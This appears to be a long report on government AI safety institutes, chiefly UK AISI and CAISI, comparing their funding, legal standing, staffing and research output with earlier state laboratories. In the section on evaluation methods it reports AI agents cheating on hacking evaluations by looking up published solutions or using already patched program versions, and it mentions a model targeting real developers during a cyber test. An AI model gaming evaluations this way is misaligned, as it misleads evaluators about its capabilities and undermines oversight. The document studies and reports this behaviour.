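The limits on publication are harder to defend. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and assigned them to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, which reportedly had to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings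 help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's plan had asked for that research.

CAISI still publishes some work. In July it and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and the November draft on measuring uplift came from CAISI's parent agency. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help attackers. But a researcher who can't publish has less to show a future employer, and the limits lower v for anyone who cares about publishing.

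It is unclear how far staff numbers have fallen. The Commerce Department publishes no headcount, ABC News mentions departures without counting them, and the centre's teams had no vacancies in September. The documents that companies publish with new models offer an indirect sign. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may reflect the centre's small budget more than politics, and findings from classified work wouldn't appear in these documents.

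### Three prime ministers in Britain

UK AISI has also survived changes of government. Labour's Keir Starmer replaced the institute's founder, Rishi Sunak, as prime minister in July 2024, and Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer. Starmer's government soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's had announced, including a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute. So a general reluctance to cancel the previous government's technology projects does little to explain why the institute survived.

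In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it more work on crime and national security. Some researchers on AI's social harms presumably lost interest, but the technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and June 2026. Both countries dropped "safety" from the name within four months of each other, so the name change can't explain why the two institutes fared so differently.

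The British institute kept its funding, and most of its changes of leadership had ordinary causes, such as Irving's wish to move back to California. The Treasury gave it more money two months after its new leaders took over in August 2026. Transformer argues that the institute also has more influence across government than CAISI does. Ministers are less likely to close a body whose advice they use, and Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while serving as the institute's Chief Technology Officer. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

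This support could disappear. The institute is part of a government department and no law establishes it, so a prime minister could move, merge or close it without a vote in Parliament. A minister could also shrink it without dismissing anyone, because most of its technical staff are probably on two-year appointments. If the institute stopped replacing them, nearly all of them would be gone within two years.

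### A battery additive, a congressional office and a digital team

NIST has been in political trouble before. In 1953, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out its director, Allen Astin, over AD-X2, a powder that a Californian company sold as a way to revive worn-out car batteries. The Bureau had found that the powder made no useful difference, and the Post Office had tried to stop the company selling it by mail. The company's founder, Jess Ritchie, persuaded several senators that officials were persecuting a small business. Weeks told the senators that the Bureau's scientists ignored "the play of the market place".

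Scientists across the country protested, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the Bureau's staff might resign. Weeks agreed within about three weeks to let Astin stay on temporarily while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. He made the reinstatement permanent in August, and the academy's committee later endorsed the Bureau's work. Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

The scientists' threat to resign worked because the government needed them, as much of the Bureau's work was for the military at the height of the Cold War. The Bureau also had a reputation built over fifty years, and an outside academy could check its results. Today's AI researchers could leave more easily than the Bureau's physicists could, but an administration that wanted less testing might be happy to see them go. CAISI also has a much shorter record, and much of its evidence is confidential, which makes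 an independent review harder. Budd, Khanna and OpenAI have all spoken up for the centre, so far without much visible effect.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had better legal protection than either AI institute has. Congress created it by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology, under a board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber. By the 1990s it had published hundreds of reports. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they wanted to show that they could cut their own institution's spending, and the OTA was easy to cut. It had about 140 permanent staff, cost roughly $22 million a year, and had few users outside Congress who would defend it. Critics also said its studies took too long. A bipartisan group of members tried to save a smaller version but failed, and the office closed in September 1995.

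Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law. Later campaigns to revive the office failed, partly because its expert staff had dispersed. So a statute is weak protection when the legislature that passed it wants the cut, and a board balanced between the parties doesn't help if one party controls the budget.

The US digital team 18F closed much faster. It was a group of engineers and designers founded in 2014 inside the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Other agencies paid it to build websites and software. In the early hours of 1 March 2025, the administration told the whole team of about 90 people that it was eliminating their jobs because their work was "non-critical". No law required the team to exist, and most of its staff were on temporary appointments, much like the engineers at UK AISI.

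Paying customers didn't protect 18F either, since the agencies that used it had no say in its closure. An inspector general found in 2016 that it had failed to cover its costs, losing over $31 million in its first few years. Login.gov, the government sign-in service that 18F helped build, kept running after the team closed. UK AISI's Inspect software might also survive if the institute closed, but the institute's staff would no longer be there to write new tests.

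### Should UK AISI have its own statute?

MPs have worried about the institute's weak legal position since its first year. In *Governance of artificial intelligence*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2024) was concerned by reports that some developers had not given it access to models before release, and asked the next government to name any that had refused. That November Kyle promised a law that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning one that ministers fund but don't run day to day. Parliament still hasn't passed one. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised some of the same concerns when it complained about the institute's missing powers.

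Much of this debate confuses two proposals. Parliament could give the institute power over companies, such as a right to test models, which would strengthen its access. Or it could just establish the institute in law and protect it from ministers, which would raise q.

The best argument for establishing UK AISI in law is that closing it would then take time and a public debate. The 2022 act that created Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research, stops ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years. An act for UK AISI could also require it to publish its evaluations, with exceptions for security, and set rules for removing its director. CAISI has neither of these protections, and badly needed one in April and the other in June. A separate body could probably also hire permanent staff without going through the civil service regulator, which would help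 the institute keep more of the people who now leave after two years.

Opponents of making the institute a separate statutory body can point out that its closeness to ministers is one of its strengths. Staff in a separate body might hear about decisions later and see less secret intelligence. Companies that now share models informally might send lawyers to meetings and provide only what the law requires, especially if the act also gave the institute powers over them. The act would also take a long time to draft, and definitions of a frontier model quickly go out of date. The institute has grown faster without a statute than the EU AI Office has with one, although the office's pay and hiring rules probably explain much of the difference.

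A badly designed act could cut the institute off from ministers and cost it some of its influence, but that is avoidable. The National Cyber Security Centre combines close ties to government with a public role, and legislation could let the institute keep staff in the Prime Minister's office. A short act that established the institute, protected its director and required publication would be worth having, even if ministers postponed the argument about access to models. It wouldn't secure the budget, which Parliament would still vote on each year, as Congress did with the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment. To secure its budget, the institute would need ministers from several parties who had used its results and wanted to keep receiving them.

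## Four earlier government-backed institutes and how they fared

Governments competed with universities and companies for scientists long before AI. This section compares four cases: a German physics laboratory founded in 1887, an American aeronautics laboratory that opened in 1920, a training programme for young doctors at the US National Institutes of Health, and Britain's national institute for AI and data science, founded in 2015. For each, it covers who joined first, how the pay compared with rivals', what the institution offered that rivals couldn't, how long original work took, and what went wrong.

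### Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt

The Reichsanstalt (Imperial Physical-Technical Institute) set standards for measuring electricity, temperature and light. Scientists in Berlin began campaigning for a state institute in 1872, according to *Der Genius Loci*, an article on its first president. They succeeded in 1887 with the help of the industrialist Werner Siemens. In 1884 he had offered the government a site in Charlottenburg, on the edge of Berlin, worth half a million marks according to an early account, *Die Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt*. His company sold electrical equipment and would benefit from reliable electrical units. He also wanted to free his friend Hermann von Helmholtz, the most famous physicist in Germany, from teaching.

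Helmholtz became the first president and stayed until his death in 1894. He brought in people he already knew, including Otto Lummer, his former assistant at the University of Berlin, and Wilhelm Wien, his former doctoral student, who joined in 1890. By contrast, in the biology departments that Agrawal and colleagues studied, most of the new hires were not the star's students.

Cahan's *An Institute for an Empire* (1989) describes the Reichsanstalt as a leading institutional innovation of its time. It was a new kind of institution because its staff did research full-time with expensive equipment and did no teaching. Hoffmann and Koch explain in *Ein Schmuckkästchen für die Physik* that its main laboratory building, the Observatorium, became a model for later research buildings.

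The pay was probably less attractive than the equipment. German professors collected lecture fees from students on top of their salaries, but the Reichsanstalt had no students. Its president also couldn't raise an offer on his own to keep someone. Carhart, an American physicist who described the institute in 1900 after working there as a guest, reports that the president had to submit salaries, promotions, the year's research plan and places for guests to a governing board, then send the board's conclusions to the government for approval.

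The institute's most famous work began because gas and electric companies were competing to light German cities and needed a reliable standard of brightness. Its physicists looked for one in the black body, an ideal object that absorbs all light falling on it and whose glow depends only on its temperature. In 1895 Wien and Lummer proposed making a black body from a heated hollow container with a small hole. Lummer and his colleague Ferdinand Kurlbaum then built electrically heated versions.

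Wien had a formula for how the radiation should vary with the wavelength λ and the temperature T:

E = C λ^(−5) e^(−c/λT)

where C and c are constants. It worked well for visible light, but by 1899 Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim were finding more radiation at long wavelengths than it predicted. In 1900 Kurlbaum and Heinrich Rubens, a professor at the nearby technical university who was working at the institute as a guest, measured wavelengths of up to about 51 micrometres, nearly a hundred times that of green light. Rubens told Max Planck of the University of Berlin about the results in October. Planck quickly found a formula that fitted them:

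E = C λ^(−5) / (e^(c/λT) − 1)

The two formulas look almost the same, and their ratio shows why the long wavelengths mattered. Planck's value divided by Wien's is

1 / (1 − e^(−c/λT))

The constant c is about 14,388 when λ is in micrometres and T is in kelvin. For green light from a black body at 1,500°C (1,773 K), c/λT is nearly 15, and the formulas differ by less than one part in a million. At 51 micrometres and the same temperature, c/λT is only 0.16, and Planck's formula gives nearly seven times as much radiation as Wien's. An institute that had only tested lamps would not have noticed this difference. Quantum theory began with the explanation of his formula that Planck presented that December.

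The Reichsanstalt produced important theory within about six years (Wien published his first major result on radiation in 1893) and its best-known measurements after 13. The radiation work continued after Helmholtz's death and peaked six years later under his successor, Friedrich Kohlrausch. Whether research can last through a change of leadership is a test of capacity that is hard to check in a young institute. The Reichsanstalt also had outside help from Rubens, who was a guest, and Planck, who never worked there.

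The people who made the measurements didn't stay long. Wien had already left for a university post in 1896, and Lummer, Pringsheim and Kurlbaum all had university posts by about 1905. Meanwhile, industry sent in more and more instruments for testing, which took staff time away from research. Testing could easily do the same at an AI safety institute, since every new model brings another round of routine tests.

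The worst damage came from politics. In 1933 the Nazi government made Johannes Stark president, and Albert Einstein lost the place he had held on the governing board since 1917. The institute's successor, PTB, gives the Einstein affair a chapter in its anniversary history (PTB, 2012). Stark had won a Nobel Prize, so his appointment would have looked like a success to anyone who judged the institute by its famous appointments.

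### Langley and its wind tunnels

The United States created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, when American aircraft were well behind Europe's. The committee's laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia began routine work in June 1920. Its first chief physicist, Edward Warner, resigned that month and later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

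*Engineer in Charge* (Hansen, 1987) shows how inexperienced the remaining staff were. In 1921 their median age was about 28. The new chief physicist, Frederick Norton, was 25 and had done "a little work" in a wind tunnel at MIT. Only one other member of staff had significant experience of aerodynamics. Most of the researchers learned nearly everything on the job. Langley did recruit excellent mechanics, toolmakers and carpenters from nearby shipyards and naval workshops.

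Their first wind tunnel was a copy of a British design that was already out of date. In a wind tunnel, air blows past a fixed model while instruments measure the forces on it. The results apply to a real aircraft only if the model and the aircraft have about the same Reynolds number:

R = ρVd/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, d the size of the object and μ the air's viscosity, or stickiness. Langley's tunnel could take models of only about one-twentieth of full size, so at the same speed R was 20 times too small. A wing 2 metres from front to back, flying at 40 metres per second, has an R of about 5.3 million, while its 10-centimetre model has an R of about 270,000. The engineers' own tests showed that the usual corrections for this were unreliable.

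In 1921, Max Munk proposed a solution, which was to put the tunnel inside a steel tank and compress the air to 20 times normal pressure. This makes the air's density (ρ) 20 times larger and leaves its viscosity (μ) almost unchanged, so the model's Reynolds number (R) rises to 5.3 million, the same as the aircraft's. Munk was a German engineer with two doctorates from Göttingen, where he had studied under Ludwig Prandtl, the leading scientist in aerodynamics. The NACA hired him in 1920, which took two orders from President Woodrow Wilson, one to let a former enemy into the country and another to give him a government job.

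Norton objected that Langley could get the same data more cheaply from test flights, but the committee approved the tunnel in March 1921 and it began working in October 1922. The National Park Service's *Variable Density Tunnel* calls it the first pressurised wind tunnel and says it established the NACA's reputation as a competent research organisation. In a little over two years, Langley had therefore gone from a copied tunnel to a better one than any of its rivals had.

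The NACA took longer to produce its most widely used results. In 1933 it published tests of 78 related wing shapes that varied in curvature and thickness. Designers could look up a suitable shape for a new aircraft instead of commissioning tests. The Douglas DC-3, the most successful airliner of its time, used wing shapes from this family.

### Why Langley's staff revolted against Munk

Munk spent his first six years with the NACA at its Washington office, working mainly on theory. The committee published over 40 of his papers, including one on a method for calculating some of a wing's properties directly from its shape, which Hansen regards as a major breakthrough. In 1926 he moved to Langley to run its aerodynamics research.

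Munk expected to direct the division as a German professor directed an institute, choosing the research and taking the credit. He ran a seminar on theory that some of the engineers found condescending, and he criticised their work in detail. His staff learned to work around him. Fred Weick ran the first test of a new device for measuring the forces on propellers without Munk, then he and the head of the laboratory staged another "first test" for Munk to watch. When Munk insisted on his own way of writing propeller measurements, Weick agreed but kept using the simpler version.

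In early 1927 all the section heads in the division resigned in protest at Munk's supervision. The head of the laboratory offered Munk a post as his adviser. Munk refused both that post and a return to Washington, and resigned. The section heads then came back. At least two other researchers left that year partly because of him.

Norton had already warned in 1921 that it would be "extremely difficult to fit him into the organization", partly because Munk was German and the war had only just ended. Hansen mainly blames the clash between two engineering cultures. The Americans wanted measurements that a designer could use, and Munk often left out the steps that led to his conclusions. But Munk had been a great success in Washington with the same background and habits, so his move into management seems to have mattered more than his nationality.

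This is a stronger warning than the finding that stars did little on average to raise existing staff's output. A research director at an AI safety institute may be a brilliant scientist who manages badly. The institute can reduce this risk by letting them do research without running a division. UK AISI has some protection because several managers share the work and its chief strategy officer used to lead its technical teams.

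Langley's wing programme continued without interruption after Munk left and a fire badly damaged the pressurised tunnel in the same year, because the younger engineers had the machine and knew how to use it. But the laboratory had lost one of the best theorists it ever employed, and Hansen doesn't suggest that anyone replaced him.

### Pay and turnover at Langley

Langley generally offered lower starting pay than industry, and candidates had to sit a civil service exam. In 1924 one of its engineers returned from a recruiting trip to Swarthmore College without any recruits. Companies had been trying to hire the final-year students for weeks, and most had already accepted jobs or were about to.

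Competition for staff became fiercer as commercial flying expanded. Sales of American aircraft rose from 789 in 1925 to over 6,000 in 1929, and manufacturers bid up wages. Between 1920 and the end of 1931, 37 of Langley's professional staff left after fairly short stays, 25 of them during the boom. Of the 14 whose next jobs are known, nine went into industry.

Hansen calls this turnover a real threat to the laboratory, but it's low by the standards of an AI safety institute. Langley employed between 39 and 79 professionals each year from 1925 to 1929. If all 25 left in those five years, about 9% of the professionals left each year, not counting anyone who left after a long stay. If everyone stayed two years, 50% would leave each year. Langley took ten years to reach 100 professionals, while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff within three years.

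Langley also benefited from some of the departures. Elliott Reid, who had run one of its wind tunnels, became a professor at Stanford and encouraged his students to consider working for the NACA, and many did. Warner, the first chief physicist, later asked Langley to supply basic data for the design of the Douglas DC-4. An AI safety institute could benefit similarly from former staff who move to universities, but former testers who join AI companies create revolving-door conflicts of interest.

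The pressure eased after the stock market crash of 1929, when several manufacturers collapsed. In 1936 John Becker, a new graduate, chose $38.50 a week at Langley over $25 in an aircraft company's workshop. Langley also had equipment that no company owned. Hansen calls the Depression the golden age of NACA recruiting.

The NACA's caution also had drawbacks. Its head of research, George Lewis, wanted nothing published until staff had checked every detail, which made its reports trustworthy but sometimes late. In 1938 two Langley researchers got $5,000 from him for what they described as a study of atomic power for aircraft, and began an early experiment in nuclear fusion. Lewis discovered the apparatus on a visit and cancelled the project on the spot. That was a defensible decision for an aeronautics laboratory, but the NACA was also late to work on the jet engine, which was within its field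 and which British and German engineers were already developing.

### The doctors who came to the NIH to avoid Vietnam

The NIH funds medical research elsewhere and also runs its own laboratories in Bethesda, Maryland. In 1953 it began taking recent medical graduates into these laboratories for two or three years, starting with about 15. The programme grew dramatically during the Vietnam War, when the government drafted doctors. Trainees became officers in the US Public Health Service, and serving there counted as military service, so they could do research near Washington instead of being sent to Vietnam.

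The draft almost removed the problem of pay. In the earlier pay condition, the rival offer w_c is usually a company's salary, but a doctor facing the draft couldn't take a private job for those years. The realistic alternative was to serve as a military doctor, and the Public Health Service paid its officers on the same scale as the armed forces. Since w_g was about equal to w_c, the NIH only had to be more attractive than the army, and for most young doctors it was by far.

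The campus itself also had much to offer. A research hospital opened there in 1953, with patients and laboratories on the same floors. Researchers had little teaching and didn't have to compete for outside grants. By the early 1960s, the campus was among the best places in the world for medical research. The programme took in 229 trainees at its peak in 1973.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, asked whether these few years changed the trainees' careers. They used index cards on the programme's applicants to identify 3,075 male doctors who came to the campus for interview between 1965 and 1975, then traced each doctor's training, jobs, publications, patents and grants.

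The economists compared trainees with applicants who passed the first screening but didn't get a place. A comparison with doctors in general would have been misleading, because people who apply for research training are more interested in research. The NIH presumably chose the better candidates, so the economists also adjusted for the differences they could observe between the two groups.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an adjustment works. Suppose that 60% of the accepted doctors came from top medical schools, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. Among the rejected, 40% of those from top schools became researchers and 10% of the others did. The rate for the whole rejected group is

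0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

If the rejected group had contained as many people from top schools as the accepted group, it would have been

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

If half of the accepted doctors became researchers, the estimated gain from the programme would be 34 percentage points in the unadjusted comparison and 22 in the adjusted one.

The trainees were twice as likely as the adjusted comparison group to choose a research career, according to a later version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. They were also less likely to give up research for purely clinical work, and over their careers they published many more papers, attracted more citations and won more grants. They mentored more people who became successful researchers, and kept the NIH's habit of moving between the laboratory and the patient.

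Interviewers may have noticed ambition or originality that doesn't appear on an index card. The adjustment can't remove that effect, which would make the estimate too high. The draft reduces this problem because many applicants wanted to avoid the war more than they wanted to do research, so enthusiasm for research explains less of who applied. Some of the effect may also have come from the NIH's prestige and the contacts trainees made there, not from what they learned. That matters more to someone who wants to copy the training than to someone who only wants to know whether such a programme produces researchers.

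Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, thought that without the programme he would probably have been treating patients in Manhattan. The oral histories that praise the campus come largely from people like him, so they leave out people the experience didn't work for.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious when the draft ended in 1973. The NIH couldn't fill its places that year, and by 1976 the programme had 108 trainees, less than half its peak, although the NIH still had its hospital, laboratories and senior scientists.

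No AI safety institute has such a supply of recruits, because no government makes able young engineers choose between testing AI models and going to war, and companies can hire any of them immediately. UK AISI's nearest equivalent is perhaps visa sponsorship, which attracts people who want to live in Britain, but AI companies sponsor visas too.

Part of the NIH's experience applies to AI safety institutes. A stay of two or three years, about as long as an appointment at UK AISI, can change what a person works on for decades. But most of the benefit went to the universities that later employed the trainees. An institute could do a great deal for AI safety by training people who then work elsewhere, without building much research capacity of its own. It would still need experienced permanent staff to supervise the trainees, as the NIH's permanent investigators did.

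A committee that reviewed the NIH in 1965 objected to the government doing research that universities were equipped to do. Alfred Gellhorn, a medical scientist at Columbia University, replied that training physicians in research was enough to justify NIH's laboratories. Now that a well-funded non-profit does alignment research similar to UK AISI's, the UK government could likewise defend the institute's work as a way to train researchers.

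### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI when Ian Hogarth began recruiting for the Taskforce in 2023. The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 at the British Library in London, originally for data science. The government put in £42 million, and five universities put in £5 million each. Its first director, until 2018, was Andrew Blake, a distinguished computer vision researcher who had run Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge.

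Eight more universities joined that year. Many of the institute's researchers were academics who worked there part-time and kept their university jobs, and often their university offices. This was a cheap way to involve good people, and it gave them colleagues from other universities and contacts in government. But the institute had little that Cambridge or Oxford lacked, and much less computing power than Google DeepMind, whose headquarters were less than a mile away.

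It is hard to say how long the institute took to produce original work, because its best papers usually have authors from several universities. In 2025, for example, Cambridge researchers worked with the institute, Microsoft and Europe's weather forecasting centre on an AI system that forecasts the weather from raw observations. The research was excellent, but it isn't clear how much of it depended on the institute. Critics have complained that in its first decade the institute contributed little to the large language models that transformed AI.

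EPSRC (2024), the research council that funds the Alan Turing Institute, published an independent panel's review of the institute's first five years. The panel recognised the institute's excellent work and the value of having a national institute. It also found that governance by more than a dozen universities had become a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024). The institute still received £100 million for the next five years.

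In December 2024, while the institute was cutting projects and jobs to concentrate on fewer subjects, about 90 of its staff signed a letter saying they had lost confidence in the leadership. In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, they accused the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing to deliver on the charity's mission. Two long-standing professors and the recently appointed chief technology officer had left in the preceding months.

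In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary who had renamed UK AISI five months earlier, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's board proposing that it shift its focus to defence, national security and sovereign capability (technology that Britain controls itself). His colleague Lord Vallance later told Parliament that the institute had to move away from a broad portfolio of projects (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September (Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025)). The Charity Commission had already opened a compliance case.

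A government is entitled to question the purpose of an institute it funds, and the reviewers had already criticised this one's organisation. But the new priorities were a poor fit for some of the people it had hired to work on health, the environment or the social effects of AI. In the terms of the pay condition, Kyle's letter lowered q, the chance that the mission would last, for staff who had joined to pursue the old mission.

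In spring 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the council's parent body, reported clear evidence of scientific excellence at the institute, but said its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends that the institute adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and resume taking outside scientific advice. UKRI also gave the institute until September to produce a plan with its next chief executive.

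The latest assessment is more favourable. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress". That finding is about the institute's direction, and it's too early to tell whether the institute is doing better research.

Better governance won't solve the Alan Turing Institute's pay problem. In June 2026 it advertised for an offensive security engineer at £45,505 to £51,465. The engineer would build test environments and tools for measuring how AI changes cyberattacks, which is close to what UK AISI's cyber staff do. The post was for two years and required eligibility for Developed Vetting, the strictest level of security clearance.

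Three months later, UK AISI was offering £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level in its advertisement for red team staff. The top of the Turing's range was 21% below £65,000. UK AISI's base salary at that level was lower than the Turing's, so the whole difference came from the technical allowance. An engineer with the clearance and the skills for both jobs would need a strong reason to choose the Turing.

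The pay gap is similar for senior posts. In October the institute advertised a permanent post for a leading scientist to build British language models (Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). The salary was £96,000 to £115,000, and the maximum was also 21% below UK AISI's highest rate. The scientist needs an international reputation and is expected to help find the funding, data and computing power for the work. The permanent contract is an advantage over UK AISI's temporary posts, particularly for someone with a family. In September the Turing was also looking for a chief technology officer to build and lead its engineering team, more than a year after the previous one left.

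In 2023 Sunak's government set up a new team inside the science department instead of giving the work to the Turing. That was probably the right choice, given the Turing's many partners and modest salaries. As a result, two publicly funded organisations in London now compete for the same cybersecurity engineers.

### How the four compare

| | Reichsanstalt | Langley | NIH programme | Alan Turing Institute |
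|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who came first | Helmholtz, then his former students | Warner, then a very young team; Munk in Washington | senior scientists already at the NIH | Blake, from Microsoft, and university academics |
| Pay against rivals | probably below a professor's total income | below industry's in the 1920s, sometimes above it in the 1930s | about the same as a drafted doctor's | about a fifth below UK AISI's for similar work in 2026 |
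| What rivals couldn't offer | full-time research in purpose-built laboratories | the first pressurised wind tunnel | an alternative to Vietnam, and a research hospital | links between 13 universities, but little equipment of its own |
| Time to original work | 6 years to Wien's result, 13 to the measurements Planck used | 2 years to the new tunnel, 13 to the main wing shapes | about 10 years for the campus to become a leader | hard to separate from the universities' own work |
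| What went wrong | routine testing, departures to universities, Nazi control | departures to industry, the revolt against Munk, excessive caution | the end of the draft halved the intake | too many partners, staff complaints, a change of mission |

Scientists came to the Reichsanstalt, Langley and the NIH for things they couldn't get elsewhere, even when the pay was no better. UK AISI's closest equivalent is its access to several companies' unreleased models. Companies can withdraw that access, as UK AISI found in September 2026, whereas Langley owned its wind tunnel. UK AISI's cyber ranges and software belong to the government, so they are a more dependable way to attract scientists if the institute keeps them ahead of what companies have.

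This pattern could easily be an accident of which institutes people remember, because historians tend to write about laboratories that succeeded. Suppose that governments set up 40 institutes and that 30 of them start by hiring a star. If six of those 30 succeed, along with two of the other ten, the success rate is 20% either way, so hiring a star made no difference. Yet six of the eight successful institutes began with a star, and a reader who knew only about those eight would think that hiring a star caused their success. The same would be true of unique equipment. A fairer sample would include government laboratories that closed quietly after ten years.

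Four cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The Reichsanstalt had Helmholtz, but it also had a free site, new laboratories and a growing electrical industry, and no one can say how it would have done with a lesser physicist in the same buildings. The Turing differs from the other three in its pay, partners, equipment and period, any of which might explain its troubles. The NIH study provides stronger evidence because it has a comparison group, but it measures what happened to the trainees and doesn't explain why the laboratories were good.

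Pay is the most serious difference from the present. The Reichsanstalt, Langley and the NIH did not compete with companies that gave employees shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Langley's competitors were aircraft manufacturers, many of them small, and they still hired away some of its best engineers in the 1920s. Those departures ended mainly because of a stock market crash and a depression, which a government can't plan for.

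## What the institutes have produced so far

UK AISI and CAISI have published enough for a first judgement of what they can do, although their three-year record is short compared with Langley's or the Reichsanstalt's. It can be judged by the four tests of research capacity: adoption by others, new findings, timeliness and continuity.

### Methods that other evaluators use

UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of tasks with target answers, a "solver" that runs the model on each task with any tools it may use, and a "scorer" that compares the result with the target. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can run old tasks on a new model or correct the scoring without rewriting the rest. Inspect also records every message, so outsiders can check the log.

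The best evidence that others have adopted Inspect is METR's decision to switch to it from Vivaria, the evaluation software METR had built itself. CAISI's staff also used Inspect to rebuild an existing test of agent hijacking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the spread of the institute's tools among AI safety non-profits as one of its main successes. Outside programmers have contributed many of the ready-made evaluations in a public collection that the institute runs with two partner organisations.

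Inspect is a clear success, but mostly as engineering. J.J. Allaire, who founded the statistics software company RStudio, led its design, so the institute did attract a first-rate developer. Inspect makes tests easier to run and repeat, but evaluators still have to decide what to test. It is also widely used, so a bug in it can affect many evaluators' results.

CAISI's best-known methods paper, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (December 2025), describes an AI tool the centre built to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Some agents had looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles, and others had found newer versions of a program with the bug already fixed. A tester who misses this will overestimate the model's capabilities. It's harder to show that anyone adopted CAISI's approach. UK AISI scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts in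 summer 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it did so because of an incident described below.

METR has had more influence on how people measure AI progress than either institute. In March 2025 it timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is

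p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time t, and β is how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is h, the length of task it finishes half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model finishes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and forecasters, journalists and the companies themselves now use the measure. So does UK AISI. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. METR had only a few dozen staff when it invented the measure, so an institute's larger headcount and budget don't guarantee better ideas.

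### The persuasion experiments

The UK AI Security Institute's most conventional scientific success is a study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, which it published with several universities in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments, rating how far they agreed with a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one side. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made.

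One study tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which had worried many people, mattered much less, as did model size. These percentages are relative, so a 51% gain would take a chatbot that normally moves people 8 points on a 100-point scale to about 12. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points, and about 30% of its checkable claims were inaccurate. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive generally also made them less accurate.

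This was probably new to the developers as well as the public, because a company has little reason to train a model to be as persuasive as possible and then publish the results. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, however, and voters who can close the window may be harder to persuade. Several of the researchers, including Chris Summerfield, the research director from Oxford, also held university posts. So the study is better evidence of what an institute can do with academic partners than of what its permanent staff could do alone.

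### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed models, whose parameters developers keep private. That delay is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in four grades of difficulty, from 18 that a technically minded beginner could solve to 8 that usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which each model had about ten attempts at a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, the institute then looked for the closed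 model that did about equally well and counted the months between their release dates.

| Open model | Equal on short tasks | Gap | On The Last Ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | equal to Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags, since it did worse on the simulated network than a closed model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking in its time. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how similar that comparison was to this one. However, AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, which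 probably makes the gap look slightly too wide.

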